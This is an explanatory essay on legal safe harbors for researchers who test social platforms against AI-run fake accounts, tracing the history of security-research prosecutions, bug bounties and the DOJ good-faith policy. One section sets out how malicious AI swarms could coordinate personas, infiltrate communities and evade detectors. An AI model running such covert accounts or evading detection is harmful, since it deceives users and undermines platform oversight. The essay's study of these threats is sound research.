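# Legal protection for researchers who test online platforms for AI-driven manipulation

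## What would a safe harbor for testing platforms protect?

A safe harbor is a promise or a law that shields conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met. Most organizations that invite outsiders to report security flaws in their software offer one, according to HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. A safe harbor for testing platforms would extend the idea to social media platforms, which are online services where users interact with one another, such as Reddit, X or TikTok. It would protect research on how well a platform can stop platform manipulation, which means using fake or covertly coordinated accounts to distort what users see or believe. This research matters more now that AI programs can run many such accounts at once, because a convincing fake account used to need a person to operate it.

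Under its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, Meta removes the fake accounts, pages and groups in any deceptive network that it identifies on Facebook or Instagram. An outsider can hardly measure how many networks Meta misses without running some fake accounts and counting how many stay up, but both Meta and X prohibit fake accounts.

### Why the published numbers do not settle it

Platforms do publish figures on fake accounts. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) said it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active users in the third quarter and about 5% in the fourth. Meta states on its *Scam Protection Center* page that it found 99.90% of the fourth-quarter accounts before anyone reported them.

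Meta calculates that last number by dividing the accounts it found unprompted by all the accounts it acted on. Fakes that nobody noticed appear in neither count, so the number is not a success rate. Suppose 2,000 covert accounts operate on a platform, and the platform removes 1,000 of them, 999 before any user complains. It can truthfully publish a figure of 99.9% while half the accounts remain active. The 4% and 5% estimates are more useful because they are attempts to count the fakes still on the platform. But Meta makes these estimates itself, and they cover fakes of every sort, so they cannot show how a careful political operation fares.

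If a researcher sets up twenty fake accounts and the platform removes five, it has caught a quarter of them. The sample is small, and the result holds only for accounts of that kind in that month, but the catch rate is based on a known total of fake accounts, which the published figures lack.

X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy is a fair example of the rules such a researcher would violate. X requires accounts to be "transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity". It bans automation outside its developer policy, invented personas that deceive others, and groups of accounts that push the same content. For severe violations, X suspends accounts permanently at first detection, and it reserves the right to suspend other accounts it believes the same person runs. Its list of permitted uses includes parody and accounts that track objects in space, but not research.

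A tester whose fake accounts posted only harmless content would still breach Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines this behavior as networks working together to mislead people with false identities, and the company enforces the rule whatever the accounts post.

### Two kinds of protection

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) divides the protection into two parts. The paper is about outsiders who test AI models against the wishes of the companies that sell them, but the division also applies to testing online platforms.

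Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. Good-faith research is testing that aims to improve security or safety and is designed to avoid harm. In the model commitment that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company treats this research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized computer access. It also waives its terms of service, the contract it sets for its users, as far as the research requires. A company can waive only its own claims, so criminal liability does not change unless a legislature or a prosecutor acts.

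A technical safe harbor is a company's promise not to suspend or block a researcher's accounts for protected research. Longpre and colleagues phrase it as a duty to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid such penalties, backed by an appeals process and reinstatement of wrongly penalized accounts.

The second promise matters because a platform can end a project without going to court. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech law center at Columbia University, describes an example in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022). Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that consenting Facebook users installed to share the advertisements they saw. In the fall of 2020, Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter. They declined to shut the plug-in down, and Facebook suspended their accounts. The suspension also cut off their access to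 Facebook's advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking how posts spread, both of which they had used in their research on disinformation.

The technical promise would have to work differently for tests of manipulation, because the researcher wants to measure whether the platform removes the test accounts. If the platform knows which accounts belong to the test and spares them, the result is worthless. The platform would therefore stay free to remove test accounts when it catches them, but would promise not to punish the researcher's other accounts or cut off her access to data once she explains what the test accounts were.

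### Watching, probing and live testing

How much protection a project needs depends on whether the researcher watches the platform, probes it or runs live tests on it. Each of these is legally and ethically more difficult than the one before.

Watching means collecting public posts or data that users volunteer. The New York University team, for example, used Ad Observer to show that Facebook's archive of political advertisements, which the company called comprehensive, missed tens of thousands of them. Researchers who only watch add nothing to the platform and deceive nobody on it, but they can still run into trouble over terms of service that ban automated collection and over the privacy of the people whose posts they gather. Watching also has a serious weakness as a check on defenses against manipulation, because researchers do not know for certain which accounts are fake, and an account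 that fools the platform may well fool them too.

Probing uses research accounts, which a researcher creates only to study how a platform responds. TheirTube, a Mozilla-funded project, runs six that simulate YouTube viewers with different ideological leanings and shows how their recommendations differ. Each is technically an inauthentic account, meaning one that misrepresents who or what runs it, but it sends false signals to a recommendation system and doesn't interact with other users. X lets one user run up to ten accounts for distinct purposes, so it might allow a probing account of this kind. Facebook's terms, as the Knight Institute described them in 2022, prohibited accounts created solely for research.

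In a live test of manipulation, a researcher runs accounts that behave like a manipulator's on the real service and records what the platform does about them. X's policy does not allow this under any reading. The researcher has some control over how much the test affects other people. It affects few bystanders if her accounts react only to her own posts, but if they argue with strangers, those strangers become research subjects, as happened when University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments in a Reddit debate forum without telling its members.

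Researchers who are sued for watching a platform can answer that they read what anyone could read. Those who probe it can usually say that their accounts misled no person. Live testers have done what the rule exists to stop, so their defense rests on their purpose and care. Existing proposals reflect these differences. The Knight Institute's draft bill, for example, would protect research accounts only if researchers take reasonable measures to avoid misleading users, a condition that probing can meet but many live tests cannot. Unfortunately, the methods that are harder to defend also produce more valuable evidence, and only live testing yields a catch rate.

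Simulation is a partial alternative to testing live platforms. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper that *Science* published in its final form in 2026, proposes placing AI agents in synthetic networks that copy a platform's web of connections, posting rhythms and recommendation logic. Defenders could then watch how hostile agents behave and recalibrate their detectors. This seems clearly worth doing for a platform's own staff. An outside researcher could build a copy of the network but not of the detection system, which the platform keeps secret, so her simulation would teach her about attackers but tell her little about whether X or Facebook catches them.

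### What AI changes

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, here by running accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use the term malicious AI swarm for a group of such agents running an influence campaign together, and they attribute five capabilities to it. The first is decentralized orchestration, in which one operator can field thousands of personas that coordinate among themselves in real time, so defenders have less of a chain of command to trace. Swarms can also infiltrate communities by mapping who is connected to whom and tailoring their appeals to each group. They can evade detection because detectors generally look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and agents can vary their behavior. They optimize continuously by trying many versions of a message and keeping the ones that draw a response. Finally, they persist, since an agent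 can stay in a community around the clock for months, which few human operators could do.

The case for outside testing depends most on how well AI-run accounts can evade detection, and researchers and at least one platform disagree about this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect human-like variety to defeat detectors that once caught copy-and-paste bots. Meta says its detection relies on behavioral and technical signals, which are meant to work however convincing the content is, and that platform defenses remain a bottleneck for attackers who use AI. It also concedes that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite". Both positions are plausible, but neither comes with a public measurement of how many AI-run accounts a platform misses, which a live test could provide.

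Quite a lot of AI-assisted manipulation has already been documented. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to AI-generated deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and to fabricated news outlets. In its August 2026 report, Meta found generative AI in every covert influence network it described, with uses ranging from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. It also removed about 575,000 mass-produced accounts, mostly dormant, which it believes someone was storing for later use. Ahead of the US midterm elections, Russian operators used bots on X to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). AI-made clips of well-known actors attacking Democrats had been appearing on X since early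 September.

None of this amounts to a swarm in the full sense. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Meta likewise has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues sort AI-enabled operations into four levels:

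- human operators use AI to write, translate or vary their messages;
- many accounts keep up distinct synthetic personas, with people still largely in charge;
- agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, under reduced supervision;
- agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

They treat the fourth level as speculative. Most of what Meta describes seems to fit the first two levels, with some networks experimenting beyond them. They consider the more immediate danger to be a hybrid in which people supply local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies volume. A live test that used only autonomous agents would therefore measure a platform's defenses against the less common kind of operation.

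The harms need the same sorting. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues foresee swarms faking a consensus, so that people adjust their opinions to a majority that does not exist. They also foresee mass harassment that drives critics out of public life, voter suppression aimed at small groups, and a slow loss of trust in courts and election authorities. As effects of swarms, these are all projections, and the paper mostly describes them with "may" and "could". The inflated view counts on X crudely resemble a fake consensus, but they are evidence of an attempt, and nobody has shown that those videos changed a vote.

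The paper warns that fabricated chatter could contaminate the data AI models learn from, and a similar harm has already been reported. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published in November 2026, Jessica Brandt describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat. The video had appeared less than two weeks earlier. That is fast for retraining, so the tools more likely took the story from live web results than from training data, though the outcome is similar for the person asking the question.

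This sort of manipulation may also have less effect than people fear. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. That research found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and it found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that human labor and blunt messaging limited the campaign and that language models remove those limits. They may be right, since models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, but it is much less certain that models would do the same in a busy feed. A live test of detection would not settle this, because it measures only whether fake accounts survive.

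### Who has an interest

Platforms have decent reasons for strict rules. Commercial data brokers and intelligence services use the same tools as academics. When the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook in 2018 to exempt public-interest research from its terms, Facebook refused, saying it could not tell good-faith users of those tools from bad-faith ones. Platforms also dislike bad press. After journalists used CrowdTangle data for a run of critical stories, Facebook broke up the team that had built the tool. Most refusals probably reflect both motives, and an outsider cannot easily separate them.

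The harm to researchers is largely that some work never gets done. The Knight Institute reports that some researchers changed their projects to stay within the terms of service and others abandoned important ones. Longpre and colleagues observed that people who test AI models may pick safer and less important problems because they can't predict how a company will react.

Testing can both help and harm users. They benefit when outsiders find problems that a platform overlooked or kept quiet. Researchers at Princeton and Northeastern, for instance, discovered that Facebook was using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target ads at them. In a live test, however, the fake accounts may deceive users who never agreed to take part. Testing could also harm users indirectly, because a platform that tightens its filters after an embarrassing test will probably lock out some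 real people along with the fake accounts.

Tests take up the time of moderators, who on Reddit are mostly volunteers. A well-made test looks just like an attack to them, so they spend as many hours on it as they would on a real one.

Regulators need evidence from outside the companies they oversee. Much of what they have now is self-reported. Meta, for example, produced the fake-account estimates in its EU report and decides which takedowns to describe in its threat reports. Live tests could give regulators an independent figure to compare with Meta's, provided researchers can publish the results without losing their accounts or being sued.

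## How did computer security move from prosecuting researchers to inviting them?

Computer security researchers were once in roughly the same position as people who test platforms today. They often had to do something a product's maker had forbidden to show that the product was unsafe, and the maker could sue them or call the police. Today most large software companies publish an address for reporting security flaws, and many pay for good reports. The change took about twenty years, and for most of that time some researchers faced punishment while others were invited to help. In 1995, an Oregon jury convicted a programmer who had cracked passwords at Intel, and Netscape began offering outsiders money for finding flaws in its web browser.

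### Four cases

The programmer was Randal Schwartz, a contractor who had left Intel's supercomputer division on bad terms but still worked for another part of the company. According to the Oregon Court of Appeals' *State v. Schwartz* (2001), he ran a password-guessing program on his old division's password file in the fall of 1993 and recovered the passwords of more than 35 people, including the general manager. He apparently hoped to win back some respect by showing that security had slipped since he left. But he realized that he had overstepped, and he told nobody. He was running the program again to get more interesting figures when an administrator noticed, and Intel went to the police.

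The jury found Schwartz guilty of three counts of computer crime. His sentence included five years of probation and $68,000 in restitution to Intel (Espiner, 2007). In 2001, the appeals court upheld the convictions but sent the restitution order back for reconsideration. Schwartz did not clear his record until 2007.

Schwartz is a poor example of an unjustly prosecuted researcher, since he logged in with a colleague's password, knowing he had no right to, and reported nothing. But the court's reasoning applies to more than his conduct. He argued that Oregon's statute was too vague because it did not specify whose authorization a person needed and required no proof of harm. The judges replied that people who do something to a company's computer against its policy, without asking for an exception, can be reasonably certain that they are breaking the law. On that reading, a company's policies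 largely determine which uses of its computers are crimes.

Edward Felten of Princeton received a legal threat over research that a music industry group had invited. The group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, had challenged the public to defeat its proposed protections for audio CDs. Felten and his colleagues took part and wrote a paper on the weaknesses they found. On April 9, 2001, *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack* (Oppenheim, 2001) urged Felten on the industry's behalf to reconsider publishing the paper. The threat rested on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works or supplying the means to do so.

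The team withdrew the paper from a conference that month and then asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, backed the suit. The industry then promised not to sue over a presentation at another conference in August, and the judge dismissed the case in November. In EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), Felten explains that his team would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling" but decided to take the industry and the government at their word. Their assurances amounted to an informal safe harbor for one team and one piece of research.

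Three months after the letter to Felten, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, at the Defcon hacker convention in Las Vegas. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a $99 program that removed the copy protection from Adobe's e-books. Publishers Weekly's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002) traces the arrest to complaints from Adobe. Sklyarov spent three weeks in jail and faced up to 25 years in prison, according to EFF's *U.S. v. ElcomSoft Sklyarov frequently asked questions*. In December 2001 prosecutors let him go home and agreed to eventually drop the charges if he testified. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft on all counts a year later.

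The Sklyarov case was about a commercial product, so it is weaker evidence about research than Felten's, although people often cite Sklyarov as a persecuted researcher. It is better evidence that prosecutors need not follow a company's wishes. Orlowski (2002) reported that Adobe urged prosecutors not to pursue the case after a public backlash, but they pursued ElcomSoft to a verdict anyway.

The last case began when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit authority, the MBTA. Three of them planned to present the work at Defcon in August 2008, leaving out details that would have let others exploit the weaknesses. EFF, which represented them, said they met the authority about a week beforehand and gave it a confidential report. Less than 48 hours before the talk, the MBTA sued them under the CFAA without warning. A judge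 issued a ten-day order barring them from disclosing anything that could help others ride free.

The order achieved very little. RJ Ryan, one of the students, recalls in *MBTA Security Analysis* that conference attendees already had the slides. The MBTA had also put the students' confidential report into the public court file, according to the ACLU (2008), a civil-liberties group that joined the defense. On August 19 a second judge lifted the order, finding that the MBTA had no likelihood of winning its CFAA claim. The two sides settled on October 7. Computerwoche's *With lawsuit settled, hackers now working with MBTA* reports that the students met with the MBTA's technical staff two weeks later.

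The MBTA had a reasonable complaint, though it chose a terrible way to make it. It had received about a week's notice of a problem that it estimated would take five months to repair.

Schwartz was the only one of these researchers to be convicted, and the only one who worked inside someone else's running computers. The others worked largely on music samples, e-book files and fare cards in their own possession, and their opponents mostly tried to stop them from telling people what they had learned or from selling a tool. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Schwartz hurt his own case by keeping quiet. Still, a researcher who runs fake accounts on a platform is closer to Schwartz's position than to Felten's, because the researcher is working on the company's machines and against its policy.

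### Bounties and deadlines

In September 1995, two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, published a serious flaw in the encryption of Netscape's browser. Netscape fixed it, and in October offered cash to anyone who found significant security flaws in the test version of its next release. This was an early bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, but hardly anyone copied it for years.

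Meanwhile, researchers and vendors disagreed about whether people who found flaws should publish them. In the early 1990s, a finder would typically report a flaw to the vendor or to CERT, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, and wait. CERT published nothing until the vendor had a fix, and some vendors took a very long time. In response, supporters of "full disclosure" posted full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, and that customers could not protect themselves from flaws they hadn't been told about. Vendors replied that publishing a flaw showed people how to exploit it who would never have found it themselves. In October 2001, after a year of serious worm outbreaks, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

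Both arguments were right about some flaws, and the compromise was a deadline. In 2000 a researcher who went by Rain Forest Puppy published a policy giving vendors five working days to respond before he felt free to publish. In the same year CERT announced that it would generally disclose flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, settled on 90 days in 2014. The general practice, now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is for the finder to report a flaw privately to the product's owner and publish after a fix or an agreed delay.

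A deadline puts pressure on the vendor because its customers will learn on a known date that the flaw exists and that the vendor had months to repair it. Without a deadline, the vendor decides when the finder may speak and loses nothing by waiting. The deadline gives the finder leverage without a lawsuit, but only if the finder can publish without being ruined and the vendor can fix the problem in time. The MBTA, for example, would have needed more than CERT's 45 days.

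Researchers also gained other places to take the flaws they found. Security companies began buying flaws from independent researchers in 2002, when iDefense opened a program, and TippingPoint followed in 2005. Government agencies and criminals were buying too. In 2009, three prominent researchers launched a campaign under the slogan "No more free bugs". They argued, reasonably, that they were doing skilled work for companies that could afford to pay for it.

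Google started paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010. In November it also invited outsiders to test its live web services, including YouTube. Researchers can test a browser on their own computers without disturbing anyone else, but YouTube runs on Google's computers and serves other people during a test, so Google wrote rules about what testers could touch. Facebook opened a similar program in 2011. Platforms have therefore let outsiders test their live systems for about fifteen years, as long as the testers are looking for software flaws.

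By then the practice was settled enough to standardize. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 30111 in 2013, on how vendors should investigate and repair reported flaws, and ISO/IEC 29147 in 2014, on how they should receive reports and inform the public. Neither standard gives researchers legal protection, but both gave cautious companies a respectable procedure to adopt, which was probably more useful to their lawyers than another argument about openness.

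### Governments follow

In the spring of 2016 the US Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, a trial bug bounty in which registered outsiders attacked a handful of its public websites. The department kept sensitive systems out of scope. More than 1,400 people signed up and submitted 138 valid reports, and the program cost about $150,000 in total. That November the department published a standing policy that let anyone report flaws in its public websites, but without payment.

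The Justice Department issued a model framework for vulnerability disclosure programs in 2017, and in 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to have one. Both recommend a safe harbor, as HackerOne notes in its customer guidance. The guidance lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors and the US Postal Service among the organizations that offer one.

Copyright law changed more slowly. The DMCA contains an exception for security testing, but it requires the owner's authorization, so it doesn't protect researchers who test without permission. Every three years, however, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. Felten and his student Alex Halderman obtained a narrow one in 2006, after Sony BMG sold music CDs whose copy protection opened security holes in its customers' computers. In 2015 the Librarian approved a broader exemption for good-faith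 security research on consumer devices, vehicles and some medical equipment, most of which took effect a year later. A 2018 revision removed the limits on device type.

The exemption would have helped less in the earlier cases than one might expect. It covers breaking a digital lock on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system if the operator agrees. It doesn't cover distributing tools for breaking locks, which prosecutors accused Sklyarov of doing. It also needs renewing every three years, and in 2024 the Librarian refused to extend it to AI research.

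The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. A later administration can withdraw this policy. Some European countries have gone further and changed the law itself.

Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who probe a system without the owner's permission, provided they intend no harm, go no further than needed to establish a flaw, and report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's consent before they publish, which removes the leverage that disclosure deadlines gave researchers elsewhere.

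Portugal followed with a decree-law in December 2025. It exempts researchers from punishment if they seek no gain beyond their normal pay, report what they find immediately to the owner and the national center, and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data they obtained. The exemption does not cover some techniques, including phishing and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). The drafters were evidently thinking of faults in machines. Someone testing a platform's defenses against manipulation has to deceive at least the platform, and so would struggle to qualify.

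The UK has promised reform but has not yet delivered it. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorized access is a crime, and good motives are no defense. Labour proposed a public-interest defense while in opposition, but it did not pass. By February 2026 Labour was in government, and TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, asking for a review of whether researchers need a defense. In May the government said it would update the Act as part of the National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that ministers had published no draft and that it was unclear whether the bill would contain a defense for research.

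Experts briefed by officials expected the UK's proposed legal protection for security researchers to be very narrow, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. It would cover scanning internet-facing systems for flaws, but not checking that a flaw is genuine. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, would qualify. They would have to do the testing themselves, without handing it to junior staff or automated systems, which would seem to exclude tests run by AI agents. The Home Office has said it is still refining the proposals with industry, so the final version may be broader.

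The same package would give the police Cybercrime Risk Orders, which restrict what a suspect may do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. A senior officer quoted in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028.

In Germany, a Justice Ministry draft that would have protected researchers lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the country's informatics society, was still calling for reform in August 2026. It also discusses trade-secret and copyright law, under which researchers can still face civil claims even if they are safe from criminal prosecution.

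### The Iowa courthouse arrests

Long after most of this had become routine, two men went to jail for a test their client had ordered. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn were penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their defenses and report the weaknesses they find. They worked for Coalfire, which the Iowa Judicial Branch, the body that runs the state's courts, had hired to test computer systems and buildings. Goodin (2026) reports in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* that the written rules allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking.

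Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, the two men set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse. They showed the deputies who arrived an authorization letter, and a deputy phoned the state court officials it named. The deputies were satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had authorized nothing, and had both men arrested for burglary. They spent 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing, and the case eventually ended.

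The sheriff had some basis for his position, because Iowa's counties own and guard the courthouses, and the state courts use space inside them (Associated Press, 2019). The court administrators who hired Coalfire said they had asked it to test electronic access to records, and denied ordering a forced entry. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, insist that the client asked for after-hours work. In a joint statement carried by the radio station KJAN (2019), Coalfire and the administrators conceded that they had interpreted the agreement differently.

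A law firm that the court system hired to investigate found ambiguous contracts and poor supervision, but no bad intent on either side. Its lawyers thought the state probably controlled security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, according to the Associated Press. They could not tell who had authority over the rest of the building. The state's chief justice immediately banned testers from breaking in or entering after hours, and required a lawyer to review every testing contract.

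DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff. In January 2026, days before the trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but a settlement doesn't establish that, and no court ruled on who could give permission. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. He is almost as angry with the Judicial Branch, which distanced itself from its testers after the arrest and which the legislature has made immune from suit.

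A written invitation therefore protected them only as far as its signer's authority extended, and nobody had checked the limits of that authority. Authority is similarly unclear on platforms. Reddit can authorize a test on its servers, but volunteer moderators run its forums, and some of them will think an experiment in their forum needed their permission.

### What caused the change

The popular explanation that companies gave up suppression because it failed is incomplete. Suppression did fail, since Felten's team presented their research four months after the threat, and the MBTA's lawsuit must have drawn more attention to its fare cards than another conference talk would have. But the MBTA sued seven years after the music industry backed down, so any lesson from that case did not spread well between industries. Failed suppression also cannot explain why Netscape was paying for flaws six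 years before anyone threatened Felten.

Pressure from buyers fits Microsoft's history better, though only in part. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its server software, and the analyst firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look at alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Customers got Microsoft to write safer software fairly quickly, but the company did not pay outsiders for reports of flaws until 2013.

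Disclosure deadlines and competition from other buyers best fit the timing of the change. CERT's deadline dates from 2000 and the first commercial purchases from 2002, and the big corporate bounties came between 2010 and 2013. By then, a company that ignored or threatened a finder could expect the flaw to be published anyway or sold to someone worse, so paying for it was cheaper. These incentives depended on finders being able to publish, which is why the defeats of 2001 and 2008 mattered, even if few executives saw this at the time.

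Governments joined this shift after it had begun. Google had been paying for reports of security flaws for six years when the Pentagon first tried it. Governments then led organizations that face little market pressure to invite researchers too, partly by example and, for US civilian agencies, by order.

Organized advocacy began early but took a long time to produce results. EFF was supporting Felten in 2001, and launched a legal-defense project for programmers two weeks before the MBTA ruling. Advocates can take much of the credit for the changes in law. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, describes the 2022 Justice Department policy as a "hard-fought victory" after years of campaigning. But campaigning was not enough by itself. British reformers were already disappointed in February 2023, according to Computer Weekly's timeline,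 and they still have not won a defense in law.

American advocates had the advantage of a working practice to point to. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that groundwork by the industry helped convince the Justice Department that independent researchers were an asset. Her company makes money from that work, so she has a reason to stress it, but the dates support her: Google had been inviting outsiders to test its live services for more than eleven years before the department told its prosecutors not to charge such researchers.

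## How does a security safe harbor work, and where does it stop fitting?

A security safe harbor is usually a few paragraphs in the rules of a company's bug bounty or disclosure program. The company promises not to sue researchers who follow its procedure, which varies little from one program to the next.

### One ordinary case

Suppose a researcher suspects that a company's website lets one customer see another's invoices. She starts by reading the program's scope, which lists the systems and methods open to testing. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, for example, limit testers to sites they know GitHub operates, because other companies run some sites under GitHub's name. The bounty rules that the AI company Anthropic posted in May 2026 forbid social engineering and attacks that overload its systems.

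If the website is in scope, the rules authorize a researcher to test it without a separate permit. Under the standard wording that HackerOne offers its customers, the customer treats good-faith research as authorized, promises not to sue or report the researcher, and waives any conflicting terms of service. Anthropic asks testers to register with an email address issued by HackerOne and to label their web traffic with their HackerOne name, which lets its staff match a report to the activity behind it.

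Next she gathers just enough evidence to prove the flaw. She creates two accounts of her own and checks whether she can view one account's invoice while logged in to the other. If she can, she stops, because opening strangers' invoices would prove nothing more and would break the rules. IBM (2025) tells researchers to stop testing as soon as they have confirmed a flaw or come across sensitive data. Anthropic forbids them to keep any data they collect and wants them to report anything they saw by accident.

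The researcher reports the flaw privately, with steps that let the company's staff reproduce it. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. The company's staff confirm that the flaw is real, prioritize it among the other reported flaws, and then write and test a fix. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, counts deployment as a further phase, since a patch doesn't protect customers until they install it. If the flaw is on a website, the company can deploy the fix itself.

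A researcher can then publish her findings, though IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after the fix is available. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing until it gives written permission, which gives the company back some of the control that disclosure deadlines took away.

Programs that offer bounties pay only the first researcher to report a flaw. Anthropic pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Many disclosure programs pay nothing but still offer a safe harbor.

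### What counts as good faith

US prosecutors and HackerOne's customers use the same definition of good-faith security research. The head of the US Copyright Office recommended it in October 2021, and the Justice Department adopted it in May 2022 for cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). That November, HackerOne (2022) launched the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard statement for companies. The definition has three conditions, and a manipulation test meets some of them more easily than others.

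The researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The department's example of bad faith is someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner. Hoping for a bounty can hardly disqualify anyone, since HackerOne's business depends on bounties. The word "flaw" is a problem for a platform tester, because a platform that fails to remove a fake account may be running code that works as its engineers intended. The tester could reasonably call a detection system a security control and its misses flaws, but would have to argue the point, unlike the researcher with the invoices.

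She must also work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This condition applies to her plan, so she doesn't necessarily lose protection if she causes harm by accident. But the plan must avoid "any" harm, and the definition doesn't provide for weighing a small harm against a large benefit. If a live test involves strangers, the plan includes deceiving them. She could argue that briefly deceiving people about who wrote a post harms nobody, and sometimes she would be right, but her protection would depend on winning that argument.

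Finally, she must use what she learns "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of the people who use them. A manipulation test fits this condition best, because the wording covers online services and their users, and "primarily" allows for an academic paper or some publicity.

### Who decides, and when

HackerOne recommends three further rules for a strong safe harbor. The first is that protection should apply by default to all good-faith, responsibly disclosed research, without the researcher having to accept particular terms when she submits a report. Otherwise she could not be sure whether anything she did before submitting was protected.

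The company should also not decide alone whether the research was in good faith. HackerOne wants the two sides to agree, and to look to best practices and standards if they can't. Anthropic instead reserves "final and sole discretion" over the question, though it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its policy. Security testers can appeal to decades of practice, but people who test platforms for manipulation have very little, so HackerOne's approach would settle fewer of their disputes.

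The last rule is that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. HackerOne's view is that if there is clear evidence of bad faith, the protection never applied, so denying it does not break this rule.

These rules are more generous than they may sound, but they don't widen a program's scope. A platform could adopt HackerOne's statement for its website and apps without allowing any fake accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne also wrote a separate statement for research on AI systems, which suggests that it didn't expect the older one to cover that research.

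### What the federal policy leaves open

*9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the Department of Justice's handbook for prosecutors, instructs them to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. They must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA. When it announced the policy, the department warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

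The policy is internal guidance and gives a defendant no right that she could enforce in court. A company can still sue her, because the revision does not affect civil liability under the CFAA, according to an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary.

It also does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer crime laws. In its bounty terms, GitHub treats permitted research as authorized under California Penal Code 502(c) as well as the CFAA, and it would not need to mention the state law if the federal one covered everything. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if they declined a case.

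The policy's treatment of terms-of-service violations probably helps platform testers more than its good-faith clause does. The department will not bring a CFAA charge merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. The policy's examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids pseudonyms and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. A tester with fake accounts could rely on this without showing that she was looking for a security flaw.

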